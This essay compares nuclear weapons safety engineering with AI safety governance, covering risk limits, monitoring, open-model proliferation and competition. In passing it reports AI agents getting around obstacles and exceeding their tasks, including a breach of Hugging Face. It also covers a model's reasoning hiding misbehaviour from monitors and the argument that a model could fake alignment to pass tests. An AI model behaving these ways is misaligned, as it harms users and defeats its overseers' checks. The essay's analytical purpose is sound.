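### No agreed limit on misbehaviour

People can easily agree on whether a warhead has exploded. Engineers could define a failure as a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT, and Walske could then set a limit on its probability. AI developers have no comparable agreed criterion for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what a system's developers or users intend.

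In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have taken advantage of this gap. They contrast the companies' policies with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks people already accept. He thought engineers should calculate risks and let society decide which to accept. Industrial safety standards also set numerical limits, and the strictest level that Khlaaf and West list allows a safety system to fail at most once in 10,000 times that it is needed.

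By contrast, the AI companies quoted by Khlaaf and West promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving a probability. Khlaaf and West believe the companies and some AI safety groups use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker standards. The pressure may even extend to nuclear power, where Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies' claims about urgent energy needs are pushing regulators to reconsider long-established safety methods.

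This criticism of vague promises is fair, but Khlaaf and West make the nuclear past sound more democratic than it was. Walske consulted Sandia's engineers and then set the limits for warheads himself, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. So the lack of a numerical limit for AI in 2026 doesn't show that AI developers are less careful than weapons designers were at a similar stage. But AI developers have much less excuse, because they can learn from how useful a clear limit was to Sandia's safety engineers.

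OpenAI's serious flags are a step toward a measurable limit. An automated monitor raises a flag when a model does something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Astra received one serious flag per 1,600 tasks or so. That rate is useful for comparing two models, but it depends on how the monitor classifies each case. It is also weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because most of these acts would do only limited harm.

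The tests may measure the wrong thing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a model that does well on virology questions but may still be unable to help someone carry out harmful work. Khlaaf and West would set limits for specific uses, much as aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft. This is a sensible start, because a hospital or an air force can define failure in its own work, but it is less helpful for a general model that millions of people use for different things.

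### Companies, copies and recalls

Governments owned the warheads, and making them required plutonium or enriched uranium, which were hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, since a few companies dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China. Developers can also get more from the chips they have by improving their methods.

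A trained model is even easier to spread. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), users can cheaply remove the usual safeguards from an AI model by training it further, and very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. This is a serious problem for a "permissive action link for AI". Soldiers can guard a bomb or take it back, and Cheney removed the SRAM-A from alert in a day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

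The difference matters less for models that stay on their developer's own servers. OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves software tools, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter rules. A company that runs the model itself can change a safeguard for every customer without sending out a kit and relying on others to install it, as Sandia had to do with the Mark 39 bomb. Long refits like those of the Cold War should therefore be much easier to avoid, provided that the company wants to make the change.

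The nuclear monopoly was also less secure than it looks in hindsight. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviewed, points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for that work.

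Private ownership adds commercial competition to the rivalry between states. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that companies' incentives will affect American security interests, which include keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would need to examine both military and economic secrets to verify an AI treaty. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example through separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. But the cartel could shut out smaller competitors, and it would have little control over openly released models that anyone can run.

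### Idle weapons and busy software

A warhead can deter an enemy without ever leaving its bunker, so countries could store warheads apart from missiles and still benefit from having them. An AI system earns money or helps an army mainly when somebody uses it. An AI company therefore couldn't adopt storage, one of the best nuclear safeguards, without giving up its product.

Heavy use also means that a very small failure rate may still be too high. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that one task in ten million caused serious harm and that customers gave AI systems a billion tasks a day. There would be a hundred serious accidents every day, compared with the Pentagon's 32 nuclear weapons accidents in three decades.

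An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, argues that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would win everything, so each country has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. That follows only if the first country would gain far more than the second. AI Frontiers argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. So far the AI Frontiers view fits better, because rival companies and countries have continued to benefit from AI without having the best model. A country that expects to benefit from second place has much less reason to launch an unsafe system, although its leaders may not see it that way.

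Frequent use also has a benefit, because it exposes small failures early. Sandia's engineers had to learn from a few crashes and burned boards, while an AI company can study thousands of ordinary mistakes. Developers can also lower a system's readiness without switching it off. In OpenAI's office tests, a rule for when the model should stop and ask for approval cut Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra, whose rate was already low. However, someone has to answer the requests, and a company competing on speed may be tempted to drop the rule.

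### Whether competition rewards safer AI

Adding a lock or a heavier explosive to make a warhead safer usually made it less convenient for the military. But an AI system that does what its user wants is safer in many situations and also a better product. OpenAI advertised Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. If customers will pay for alignment, competition could encourage a kind of safety that Cold War commanders often resisted. The results in the table are consistent with this, since Astra was more capable than Sol and better behaved.

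However, customers can reward only what they notice. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, but probably not one that behaves well because it expects to be checked. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model that was only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. That possibility is hard to rule out, but it isn't evidence that Astra is pretending. More concretely, OpenAI itself found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. The company takes this seriously but released Astra anyway because the model respected restrictions more often.

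Customers may also want some of the behaviour that causes trouble. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. A user with a deadline may be pleased when an agent gets around an obstacle, though probably not if the obstacle is another company's security system. The breach of Hugging Face was an extreme case of agents going beyond their task.

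A perfectly obedient system can still be unsafe. Khlaaf and West stress that in traditional engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people or its surroundings, including when it works as its designers intended. An obedient AI agent can help a criminal or carry out a military order based on a false alarm, just as a missile crew could correctly follow a mistaken order to launch.

Competition therefore probably helps reduce the AI failures that annoy customers, whereas rivalry did less to make many old warheads safer. The commercial incentive is much weaker for failures that are rare, hidden or harmful to people other than the customer. A company that spends months investigating those failures may lose customers to one that does not.

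### Disagreement about the danger

After August 1945, nobody could doubt that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. Experts still disagree about what AI could do. The Federation of American Scientists describes three broad views:

- AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and systems that people use too early.
- AI is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, and will spread gradually through imperfect institutions.
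- AI may become an independent power that people cannot control.

This makes restraint harder, because a government that holds the first view will see little reason to give up an advantage to prevent the third. A rival's progress is also harder to see. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this among the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy. Foreign instruments can detect a large nuclear test, but a company can train a powerful model in a data centre without giving any similar signal.

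Still, people who agreed that the bomb was dangerous disagreed about the risk of accidents, as the long dispute over Peurifoy's warnings shows. The shock of Hiroshima also failed to bring about international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

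People can also support better testing without agreeing about the worst case. Khlaaf and West dismiss many warnings about human extinction as speculative, yet they want stricter limits than the companies have accepted. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI could support most of those limits for military systems and power stations.

### Lessons that survive the differences

Safeguards protect best when they don't all fail for the same reason. This was true of strong links and launch officers, and it matters at least as much when one AI model checks another. If a second model is checking an agent, a barrier that keeps the agent off the internet adds useful protection because it doesn't depend on either model's judgment, although engineers can still set it up badly.

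Outsiders also need the power to delay a system, and they need to see it earlier than Fletcher's committee saw Minuteman. Apollo tested Astra when it was nearly finished and major changes would probably have been expensive. In three days, Apollo found some bad behaviour but did not have time to resolve doubts about the tests themselves.

Developers should decide in advance which failures they will report, as one of the works Hatz reviewed recommends. The Pentagon's count of nuclear accidents depended heavily on which definition its researchers used. AI companies can save their own records now and agree on definitions before an embarrassing failure gives them a reason to choose narrow ones.

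When nobody can show that a safeguard works, it is wise to reduce how much depends on it. Flying fewer armed bombers would have done this. An AI company can give a new agent fewer permissions, release it to fewer customers or require approval for actions that are hard to undo. These limits cost money and may let a competitor get ahead. The company can relax them as evidence improves, but it cannot take back a model released for anyone to copy.
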